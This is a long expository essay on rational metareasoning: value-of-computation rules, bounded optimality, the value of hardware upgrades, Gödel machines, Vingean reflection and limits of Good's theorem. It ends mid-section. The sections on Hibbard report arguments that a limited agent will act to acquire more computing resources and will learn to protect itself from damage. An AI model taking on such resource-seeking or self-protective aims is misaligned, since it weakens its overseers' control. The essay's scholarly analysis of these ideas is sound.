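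The number of simulations an agent runs can be much larger than the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option, but each simulation slightly reduces its utility. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure returns its beliefs to where they started. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again, because the agent can't recover the utility it has already lost. The best policy can therefore lose more utility to simulation than the decision is worth.

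The value of a computation also depends on the agent's other options. In another of their examples, an agent chooses among X, Y and a safe option. X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Before choosing, the agent can compute the value of X or Y, and each computation subtracts 0.2 from its utility. If the safe option is worth 0, the best plan starts with X and has an expected value of 1.05, against 1.01 for starting with Y. If the safe option is worth 1, the best plan starts with Y and has an expected value of 1.20, against 1.14 for starting with X. We therefore can't give each computation a fixed score and always choose the one with the highest score.

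### Looking one step ahead

The simplest way to approximate the best policy is to treat every computation as if it were the last. The agent calculates $VOC_1$ for each computation, carries out the one with the highest value, and stops when none is positive.

This rule fails when a computation is useful only in combination with another. Suppose B is worth 8 if two unknown digits are both odd or both even, and 0 otherwise. Finding either digit costs 0.5. After the agent finds one digit, the two values of B are still equally likely, so the first step has a $VOC_1$ of −0.5. An agent following the one-step rule therefore stops immediately and takes A for 5. If it instead found both digits, it would expect $6.5 - 1 = 5.5$, which is 0.5 more than it gets by stopping.

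The same thing happens when evidence accumulates gradually. Suppose one option is known to succeed 70% of the time, and the agent knows nothing about the other, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and expects 0.5. A single simulated success raises this to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so no single simulation can change the agent's choice. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, raise it to 3/4. A plan to simulate once, and once more after a success, raises the chance of choosing an option that succeeds by about 0.017 on average. It uses 1.5 simulations on average, so if a success has a utility of 1, the plan is worthwhile when each simulation reduces utility by less than about 0.011.

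Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best policy computes too. The rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. It is exactly right when each further computation adds less than the one before. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this condition fails. An official must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado, and failing to evacuate would be a very serious mistake if the tornado hit. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people in place, but two or more might be.

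A less short-sighted rule, which Hay and colleagues call "blinkered", considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. It would handle the two digits correctly, since both concern B. In a test with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

### Deciding whether to think also takes thought

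Comparing a gain of 1.5 with a cost of 1 is easy, but in realistic problems, finding the best metalevel policy can be harder than solving the problem it is meant to help with. Sezener cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that this is so for a general class of problems. Even with one known option and one to simulate, the method that Hay and colleagues describe can take a number of steps proportional to $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the cost of one simulation. If $c$ falls to a tenth of its value, working out when to stop simulating can take a hundred times as much work.

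The metalevel decision problem penalizes the agent for computations about B, but not for working out which of those computations to do. Suppose an agent already has the best metalevel policy, and someone offers to calculate whether looking into B is worthwhile. The agent is already certain of the answer, so the calculation has no value to it, by the same proof that applied to omniscient agents. The idealization has only moved up one level, so the model assigns a value to thinking about B but none to thinking about whether to think about B.

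Yet a real agent can gain from thinking at this level. Suppose it faces many choices between A and B. The calculation about B costs 1 in half of them and 2 in the other half, and it takes some work to find out which case applies. Before the cost of that work, the agent's expected results are:

| Rule | Calculation costs 1 | Calculation costs 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calculate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
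| Always calculate | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Calculate only when it costs 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.25 |

Finding out the cost is worth 0.25 per decision. If the work involved loses the agent 0.3, it does better to follow one of the simple rules without checking. But the agent has to know the 0.25 figure to conclude this, and computing that figure also takes work. We could add a third level to the model to account for this work, but if we assume the agent has the best policy for that level, we again leave out the work of finding the policy. Horvitz saw this problem in 1987 and warned of an "infinite analytical regress".

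The agent still gains 1.5 from calculating the value of B, despite the regress. But the regress means we can't describe a bounded agent as one that always does the best possible amount of thinking, because finding that amount may take more computing power than the agent has.

### Ending the regress

Horvitz proposed to limit metalevel effort by rules of thumb or by experience. This stops the regress because some procedure then runs without a prior calculation of whether it is worth running. Any physical machine has to start with such a procedure, so what matters is how good the procedure is. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it, and examined the value of metareasoning itself. A designer can do this analysis in advance, so that it doesn't delay a patient's treatment.

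Sezener replies that metareasoning doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Perfect metareasoning may well be worse than none, because it can take more computation to reach the same decision, but a moderate amount can be better than either. He compares this with ways of training a neural network. Random changes take little computation but achieve little, while Newton's method finds a very good change but takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent makes many rough improvements that each take little computation, and it often works best.

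A third response is to evaluate the agent's whole program rather than each of its choices about what to compute, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

#### An approximate rule in Go

Hay and colleagues tested an approximate rule in the board game Go. Go programs of the time chose moves by simulating many random continuations, and a popular method for selecting which ones to simulate was called UCT. UCT's mathematics comes from problems in which every trial has real consequences, so it tends to avoid moves that look bad. But a simulated blunder uses only computing time, so it may be worth simulating a doubtful move to find out whether it is good.

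A modified version of Pachi, a strong Go program, used estimates of the value of information to choose which first moves to simulate. It stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later in the game. It played against the UCT version on a 9 × 9 board, with 1,000 repetitions of each experiment. Its highest win rate was 64%, at 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller when the programs had very few simulations, because stopping early then led to poor moves, and when they had so many that the saved ones made little difference.

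Even this program relied on a procedure not derived from the theory. Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by trying different values and still used UCT for every move after the first in each simulation.

#### Learning which computations are worthwhile

An agent can also learn a metalevel policy from practice. Callaway and colleagues start from the fact that the benefit of continuing to compute usually lies between the benefit of one more step and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to calculate. Their program takes a weighted average of such quantities, subtracts a multiple of the cost, and learns the weights by trial and error.

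In one test, the program predicted which of two outcomes would occur, earning 1 if right and −1 if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of unreliable evidence, with a deduction from its reward for each. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so Callaway and colleagues could compare the learned policy with the best one. At every deduction they tried, from very small to very large, the learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the best policy. Where the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, the learned one did 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule. The one-step value was an accurate guide by itself when the deduction was large, but the value of perfect information mattered more when the deduction was small, because the program could then combine many pieces of evidence without losing much reward.

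The learned policy takes little computation to apply, but training it took 500 rounds of 2,500 practice decisions, or 1.25 million decisions. Training is worthwhile only if similar decisions come up often enough, and someone still has to decide how long to train. In a more realistic scenario about tornado evacuations, Callaway and colleagues report that their method was useful even after they accounted for the computation the metareasoning itself required.

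People can use learned policies too. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) turned such policies into flowcharts that show a person what to look up next and when to stop. Someone who follows a flowchart doesn't have to calculate the value of any computation. In three large experiments, the flowcharts significantly improved people's planning.

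### Language models that pay for their thinking

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token they produce (a word or part of a word) takes computing time, so a longer chain of reasoning should improve the answer by enough to justify its length. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to make this trade-off. They scored a chain of reasoning by how much it increased the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, minus a charge for each token:

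$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, $z$ is the chain of reasoning, $\ell(z)$ is its length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. De Sabbata and colleagues had the model generate four chains for each question, then trained it on those that scored above average. They repeated this for five rounds, using questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, and compared the results with STaR, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers.

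| Model and training method | Accuracy | Average tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 222.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with token charge | 50.1% | 170.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with token charge | 63.5% | 146.2 |

The accuracy figures have error margins of nearly two percentage points, so the gains in accuracy are uncertain, but the 23% and 32% reductions in tokens are clear. The models also learned to write less on questions they could have answered without reasoning. However, the score uses the correct answer, which is available only in training. It measures how much a chain of reasoning turned out to be worth, while the value of a computation is an estimate made beforehand. The trained model's behavior reflects past scores, but the model doesn't necessarily estimate anything before it starts to reason.

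In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models have useful information about when to stop even without this training, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. They also note that longer reasoning is often no more accurate than shorter reasoning, and is sometimes less accurate.

Dividing a limited amount of computation among several problems is harder. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model could see all the questions and their point values, and had a single token budget for the whole exam. A good strategy would favour questions worth many points for few tokens. To identify these, Fan and colleagues also had each model answer every question separately with a generous budget.

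The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on overlapped by 59% with an equally large set of the best-value questions, the same as a random selection would. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. The models spent almost a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the generous budget. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 percentage points, than when they received each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of handling many questions in one prompt. When instructed to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but still took little account of the points.

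The models tested were five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so larger commercial models might do better. But the result shows that a computation can be valuable to a system even when the system doesn't choose it. The tokens the models used on a hopeless early question would have earned points on other questions, and the models had most of the information needed to work this out.

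A separate procedure for choosing what to work on may help. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that makes these choices in an explicit metareasoning step. At the main budget settings, it did better than agents using the same models without this step in every matched comparison across three frontier models and four benchmarks. It also kept improving with larger budgets, where the ordinary agents often levelled off. But it used more of its budget than they did, so some of its advantage may come from doing more computation rather than choosing it better.

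## The value of more hardware, and how an agent can foresee it

The value of a computation helps an agent decide how to use the machine it already has, but it doesn't measure what a better machine would be worth. To work that out, we have to compare all the programs that each machine can run.

### The best program for a machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes judging agents by their whole programs and optimizing those programs, because designers control them directly. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, which no real program can provide, because choosing an action takes time. A weaker standard requires only that a program eventually find the action that would have been best when it started. A chess program is rational by that standard even if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long to move.

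A machine $M$ comes with a set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs it can run. In each time step, $M$ runs the program a little further, and the program may output an action or may still be working. The environment carries on in either case. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on machine $M$, averaged over a set of possible environments $\mathbf{E}$. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest such value:

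$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A program is therefore boundedly optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is enormous but finite, and at least one of them has the best expected results, though nobody knows which.

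This definition stops the regress of thinking about whether to think. The best program only has to get good results, which already reflect any time it spends on thinking or metareasoning. It doesn't have to prove that it is the best or justify each of its computations.

We can now define the value of a machine as the expected utility of its best program:

$$V(M) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

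Replacing $M$ with $M'$ is worth $V(M') - V(M)$, minus the price. The difference $V(M') - V(M)$ is never negative if $M'$ can run every program of $M$ at least as fast in the same environment. The best program for $M$ can then run on $M'$, with pauses added so that each action comes at the same moment as before. The environment receives the same actions, so the result is the same. $M'$ can therefore achieve at least $V(M)$, and it may have a better program.

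#### Faster machines and deadlines

Russell and Subramanian consider three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. With a deadline of six seconds, that is the 5-second rule, so $V(M) = 0.5$. A machine 10% faster adds no value, because it would still need about 6.4 seconds to run the 7-second rule. A machine 20% faster would finish that rule in about 5.8 seconds, which raises the value to 0.7.

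An uncertain deadline smooths out these jumps. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and the agent then uses the best decision it has so far. The best program runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, and has an expected value of 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the same program has an expected value of 0.375, but going straight to the best rule raises this to $0.7 \times 0.65 = 0.455$. The upgrade therefore adds 0.205, and the agent gets 0.08 of that only if it also changes its program.

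Speed can also make up for the designer not knowing the deadline, or even when it is likely to come. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs solutions for longer and longer deadlines, one after another. With these three rules and a machine four times as fast, its decision at every moment is at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine.

A better program can sometimes improve results without new hardware. In Russell and Subramanian's simulated mail sorter, a machine read postcodes with a series of neural networks, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, until the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best series did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine. $V(M)$ already includes these gains, so $V(M') - V(M)$ measures only what the hardware adds. The owner of a badly programmed machine may do better to fix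 the program first.

### Ten bets an hour

Suppose a bookmaker offers ten bets an hour on digits of π. As before, each bet costs 2 and pays 10 if a certain distant digit is 7. Each bet concerns a new digit. Checking a digit is worth 0.8 on average, and the agent declines any bet it hasn't checked. If running the machine costs nothing, the agent's expected earnings depend on how many digits it can check:

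| Digits checked per hour | Earnings per hour | Value of being able to check three more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that can check three digits should pay up to 2.4 an hour for a machine that can check six. Once it can check all ten, it earns 8 an hour, the same as the omniscient agent earns without any machine, and extra speed is worth nothing. No upgrade can raise earnings above 8 an hour, so a machine can add at most 8 minus what the agent earns now.

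The example also shows that the value of a faster machine differs from the value of a computation. A fourth check on the slow machine would add nothing, because it would have to replace one of the other three, but a faster machine is worth 2.4 an hour. If the machine can check ten digits, a faster one is worth nothing, even though each check is worth 0.8.

The gains usually shrink before they reach zero, because a good program does the most valuable work first. If five of the bets cost 2 and the other five cost 5, checking each cheaper bet is worth 0.8 and checking each of the others is worth 0.5. The agent then earns 2.4 with three checks, 4.5 with six and 6.5 with ten, so going from three checks to six is worth 2.1 instead of 2.4.

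These figures depend on the bets covering more digits than the machine can store. If the same ten digits came up every hour, the best program would contain a list of the right answers, and even the slowest machine would earn 8. The definition of $V(M)$ limits what the machine can compute but not how well the designer chooses a program, so it selects this program however hard it would be to find.

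### Why a limited agent may see no reason to upgrade

In Russell and Subramanian's model, the agent's actions can't change the machine it runs on. Whoever chooses the machine can use $V(M') - V(M)$ to measure what an upgrade from $M$ to $M'$ is worth, but the agent itself, like AIXItl, may have no way to represent that value.

Suppose the agent that checks three digits an hour can now buy a faster processor. If it predicts that it will always check three digits an hour, the purchase looks like a pure loss. The purchase looks worthwhile only if the agent's model of the future makes the number of checks depend on the processor. A bounded agent therefore needs some representation of its own limits before it can work out that it should reduce them.

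Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), explains why this is hard for agents that plan by looking ahead. Such an agent values a history $h$ by imagining what could follow it:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility of the history so far, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later utility less weight, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$. A real agent can only approximate these quantities. With more computing power, its approximations would be more accurate and its choices better. But it can't use its present computing power to calculate what it would calculate with more, and the environment would keep changing while the agent slowly simulated a faster version of itself.

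The betting agent can avoid this problem because it needs to know only the average gain from a check, not what any particular check would reveal. It can calculate that average as 0.8. In most real problems, nobody has a formula for the average gain from better reasoning, so Hibbard proposes that the agent learn it from experience.

Hibbard's paper says that a limited agent will act to increase its computing resources, because more accurate approximations help it to maximize utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) adds the condition that the agent must model the consequences of its own limits. The book also proves that an agent without such limits, which can calculate its values exactly, never changes its policy if it interacts with the environment only through actions and observations and changes its policy only for a strict improvement. At each step, the agent already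 chooses the best combination of an action and a policy to follow afterwards, so no other policy can do better.

### An agent that learns from its upgrades

Hibbard's self-modeling agent replaces looking ahead with a record of how well its past actions turned out. At each time $t$, it chooses an action as follows:

1. For every past action, it adds up the utility that followed, giving less weight to later steps. It scales the sum up to allow for the future it hasn't seen yet. For the action at step $i$, the result (rounded to one of a finite set of values) is
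$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}}.$$
2. It adds these values to its history, next to the observations.
3. It looks for a program that explains the expanded history well. Shorter programs get more weight, as in AIXI.
4. It uses that program to predict the value that would follow each action now available, and takes the action with the highest average prediction.

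The program it finds is a model of both the environment and the agent's own results. Since the agent doesn't plan beyond its next action, it doesn't have to assume that it will keep the same hardware or reason the same way later. If past upgrades have raised its utility, the model can predict that another one will too.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent gets a utility of 0.2 at every step. Installing a new processor takes one step, in which the agent gets nothing, and it then gets 0.4 at every step. Carrying on without the processor has a value of $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. One step after the installation, the formula gives installing a value of only $0.36/0.19 \approx 1.9$. This rises to about 2.5 after another step and eventually approaches 3.6. The agent therefore has to wait before it can tell from its record that the upgrade was worthwhile.

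The agent also has to work out which action produced the later gains. In the long run, an ordinary action taken just before the installation gets a value of $0.2 + 0.9 \times 3.6 = 3.44$, because those gains count towards it too. To separate the effects of the two actions, the agent needs enough varied experience of what happens with and without an upgrade.

Hibbard's evidence that such learning is possible comes from chess. In a 2013 study, Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. A designer can use this to estimate how well an improved program will play before building it, without knowing any of the moves it will make.

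If an agent's average score has risen significantly every time it upgraded its hardware, a model far too small to simulate the world, or the agent in it, can still predict a higher score after the next upgrade. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this idea in a message that Hibbard (2015) answered.

#### What the agent has to learn first

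An agent that has never had an upgrade has no such record. Hibbard's book therefore proposes three stages. In the first, the agent learns about its environment while safe substitutes choose its actions. In the second, its designers force various self-improvements on it so that it learns their effects, and expose it to damage so that it learns the value of protecting itself. In the third, it chooses freely whether to upgrade. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that can also learn by watching other agents improve, because one model covers both the environment and its own results.

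Past upgrades can be a poor guide to future ones. Suppose the betting agent has gone from checking one digit an hour to two and then three, and its hourly earnings have risen from 0.8 to 1.6 and then 2.4. If it simply extends this pattern, it will expect to earn 9.6 an hour with a machine that can check twelve digits an hour. But there are only ten bets an hour, so the most it can earn is 8. The agent will overpay for the larger machine unless its model includes the number of bets.

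The self-modeling agent is computable, but finding its ideal model would take far more computing than any machine could provide. Hibbard expects real versions to rely on approximate methods such as deep learning. These agents' predictions about upgrades would then be statistical estimates that could be wrong. The agent also needs a way to decide how much computing to spend on its model of itself, which Hibbard's equations don't include.

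Self-AIXI, the variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy, has a related design. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as replacing planning with an interaction between a model of itself and a model of its environment. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't assume that its later choices will be optimal. But to value a hardware upgrade, it would also have to model how its hardware affects those choices.

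### When the environment runs the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) made the agent's hardware part of its world. They started from a self-modifying version of bounded optimality, in which an agent can rewrite its program but has a fixed number of steps and bits of memory. They then put the program and memory inside the environment, where people or accidents could change them, but an outside device with unlimited computing power still ran the program. In the final version, the environment also runs the program, so the agent gets only as much computing as the environment provides.

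The value of such an agent is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's entire state at step $t$, including its program and memory, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the series of its earlier states. The function $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment produces each next state, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on utility at step $t$. The formula contains no separate actions or observations, because both are changes in the shared world. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which must fit within a set length. The best agent is the one with the highest value.

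In this model, buying a computer is an ordinary event that can change how the agent runs. Suppose the betting agent will operate for 100 hours. A program that keeps its slow machine earns 240. Another program spends 60 at the start on a machine that can check six digits an hour, moves to that machine and earns $480 - 60 = 420$. The second program has the higher value, so it ranks higher under the definition.

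The second program might never have calculated that the purchase was worthwhile, since its designer could have written "buy the faster machine" as its first instruction. Orseau and Ring note that whether the best agent reasons about itself depends on what works best in its environment. A fixed instruction can be enough in a predictable world, but an agent that meets unfamiliar offers needs a model like Hibbard's to judge them for itself.

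The definition depends on $\rho$, which describes how the whole world works, including its effects on the agent. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about $\rho$, and Hibbard objects that they give no method for calculating it. Orseau and Ring's model can represent an agent that seeks better hardware, but it doesn't show that most agents would. In a world where nobody sells computers, or where the agent already wins every bet it can, the best program would do nothing to get more computing power.

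*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from a similar idea. Its environment is a universal computer that can simulate any algorithm, including the agent.

### Proof before any change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that rewrites its own program only after proving that the change is useful. Its initial software has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for new code, together with a proof that running that code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. When the machine finds both, it runs the code, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

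The proofs start from axioms, supplied by the designer, that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, the rewards, and the resources that computing uses. The utility covers the machine's remaining lifetime, so a slow program loses reward if it misses opportunities. The proof must also account for the chance of finding a better change later if the software is left alone. This prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement when it would do better to keep searching.

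A Gödel machine can therefore value faster software, unlike AIXItl, whose proof search is fixed. Valuing faster hardware is harder, because Schmidhuber's axioms describe hardware that follows a fixed rule from one step to the next. Orseau and Ring point out that, as defined, the machine can neither predict nor control changes to the device it runs on. If the axioms described a second computer, the machine could still treat that computer as part of the environment and prove that its answers were worth paying for.

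Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, even if it has unlimited computing power. In the bets on π, for example, suppose new software would let the machine check six digits an hour instead of three. The extra checks are worthwhile only if 7s come up often enough, but nobody has proved that 7 appears infinitely often in π. The machine could calculate the relevant digits to complete its proof, but that is the work the software was meant to speed up. Hibbard's agent could instead rely on its record of past earnings. A designer could give the Gödel machine a statistical axiom about the digits, but the machine's conclusions would then depend on that axiom being right.

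Requiring proof has other attractions. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs must supply proofs with their changes, so that people can establish what they will do even as they rewrite themselves.

### Trusting a more capable successor

An upgrade helps an agent only if the upgraded version uses its extra power for the same goals. The agent has to judge this without knowing what the upgraded version will do, because if it could work that out, it wouldn't need the upgrade. Arbital uses the term *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for an agent's reasoning about a system whose exact outputs it can't predict, especially a system similar to itself. Arbital's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched, so they had good reason to believe its moves were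 aimed at winning.

The same problem arises when an agent thinks for longer on its existing hardware. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who understands itself and wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected that thinking to be directed at losing.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. In the approach Arbital describes, the agent tries to prove a general statement, such as "every action my successor takes will be safe", rather than reasoning about each action individually. The natural way to prove this is to argue that the successor takes an action only after proving it safe, and that whatever it proves is true.

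Löb's theorem creates a problem for the last step. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves $A$, then $A$ is true", it can prove $A$. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't prove in general that a successor using the same system will prove only truths, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

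MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarizes earlier work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents like Orseau and Ring's. In one model based on formal logic, they found that simple approaches fail in one of two ways. Some agents can't justify even obviously safe changes to themselves, because of the Löbian obstacle. Others trust their successors too easily and put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that needs to press a button at some point may reason that it needn't do so now because its successor will make sure of it, and if every successor reasons the same way, none of them presses the button.

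Hibbard thinks agents can avoid these logical problems because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, which he puts at most at $10^{120}$ bits. If an agent considers only finitely many possible histories and programs, some procedure can settle every question about them, so the agent doesn't need the full theory of arithmetic. But checking that many possibilities would take far more computing power than any agent has. Hibbard considers inaccurate models and limited memory and speed the more serious problems. An agent with those limits still has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to trust a faster version of itself.

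## When free computation makes an agent worse off

An agent may turn down a computation because it uses too many resources. Turning down a free computation is harder to explain, since the agent could always ignore the result. In 1967, I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has a negative expected value. His theorem is about observations, and it extends to thinking only under conditions that can fail. When those conditions fail, an agent can end up worse off by working something out for free.

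### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can choose an action now, or make a free observation $o$ and then choose from the same actions. Good's theorem states that

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a E(U \mid a,o)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_o P(o)\,E(U \mid a,o).$$

The left side is the expected utility of observing first, and the right side is the expected utility of acting immediately. To prove the inequality, let $a^*$ be the action the agent would choose without observing. Whatever it observes, it can still choose $a^*$, so the best action after observing $o$ has an expected utility of at least $E(U \mid a^*,o)$. Multiplying by $P(o)$ and summing over all observations gives the result.

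In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. Picking the best tax system for each state separately produces at least as much income as using one system for the whole country.

The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which many people don't. Ahmed and Salow use an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which a fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have \$5 million if the number is between 2 and 11 than \$1 million if it is between 1 and 11. But most would also rather have a certain \$1 million than a gamble that pays \$5 million for 2 to 11, nothing for 1 and \$1 million for anything higher. Suppose they can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options in each decision pay the same. If it isn't, the two decisions become identical, so anyone who then chooses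 the same way in both will, in one of them, take an option they now reject. This gives them a reason to avoid the free information. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

### When the information comes from thinking

Skyrms extended the theorem to changes of mind that involve no observation. Let $P$ be the agent's present probabilities and $P'$ the ones it will have after thinking. For any claim $q$ and any probabilities $p$ that the agent might end up with, he requires that

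$$P(q \mid P' = p) = p(q).$$

If the agent supposes that thinking will lead it to particular probabilities, it already accepts those probabilities under that supposition. Each possible final opinion can then take the place of an observation in Good's proof. The argument still works when thinking ends without certainty, as it often does, because Graves had already extended the proof to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

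This condition implies that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of its possible later ones. That equality alone is not enough, as an example from Ahmed and Salow shows. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. She knows in advance that a glance works this way, but afterwards she doesn't know exactly which three positions remain, so she can't pick out the middle one. If the hand is at 53, she thinks 52, 53 and 54 equally likely, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3. If the hand is at an even position, she gives "even" a probability of 1/3. Her probability before looking is 1/2, the average of the two. Yet a glance always makes her favour the wrong answer. If a bet on "even" or "odd" costs 0.60 and pays 1, she will buy neither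 without looking, but after looking she will buy the losing one. She can work this out beforehand, so she has a reason not to look.

Some philosophers deny that anyone could be in her situation. They argue that she would know which three positions were left and could infer that the hand was at the middle one. But the example shows that the stronger condition excludes an agent whose later opinions average out correctly but point away from the truth.

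Free thinking is therefore sure to be worth accepting only under these conditions:

- On the supposition that it will end up with certain probabilities, the agent already accepts them.
- The agent expects its later self to choose the action that is best by those probabilities and by its present goals.
- Thinking affects nothing else that matters to the agent. In particular, nobody reacts to its having thought.

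Skyrms gives examples in which an agent can't trust its later self. In one, a captor is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. In another, a compulsive loser draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst action.

The last condition can fail even when no one else is involved. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she finds out who the villain is, she will enjoy the biography more than the novel. Working out the answer from the first chapter would spoil the novel just as much.

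#### What logical inductors supply

The self-trust theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors satisfy an approximate version of the first condition. They supply only part of the second, because they concern only the inductor's later beliefs, and an agent built around an inductor would also have to know that its later self will act on those beliefs.

Even the first condition holds only in the long run. In the bet that costs 2 and pays 10 if a digit of π is 7, calculating the digit is worth 0.8. But on some early day, the inductor's prices might imply that a digit it will later be sure is a 7 has only a 15% chance of being one. The agent would then expect to lose 0.5 on each bet it takes after calculating, so it would rather not calculate. The theorems imply that such distrust eventually becomes too small to matter here, but not how soon.

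#### Thinking without end

Accepting each free step of thinking can also be a bad policy overall. Skyrms points out that if there is always more free information and the agent can always postpone its decision, an agent that never turns information down will never act.

He also describes a demon who has put \$1,000 in box A if she predicted that the agent would take B, and \$1,100 in box B if she predicted that it would take A. As soon as the agent leans towards one box, the other looks better, so it may deliberate forever. If it can't toss a coin, it may do better to pick a box at once. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it compares choosing now with choosing later, and this agent might never choose.

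### Paying because of a digit of π

Other people's reactions can make free computation much more harmful. Suppose a reliable predictor calculates whether a distant digit of π is odd or even. If it is even, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 had the digit been even. The agent knows these rules but hasn't calculated the digit, so it assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that originally used a coin toss.

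| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

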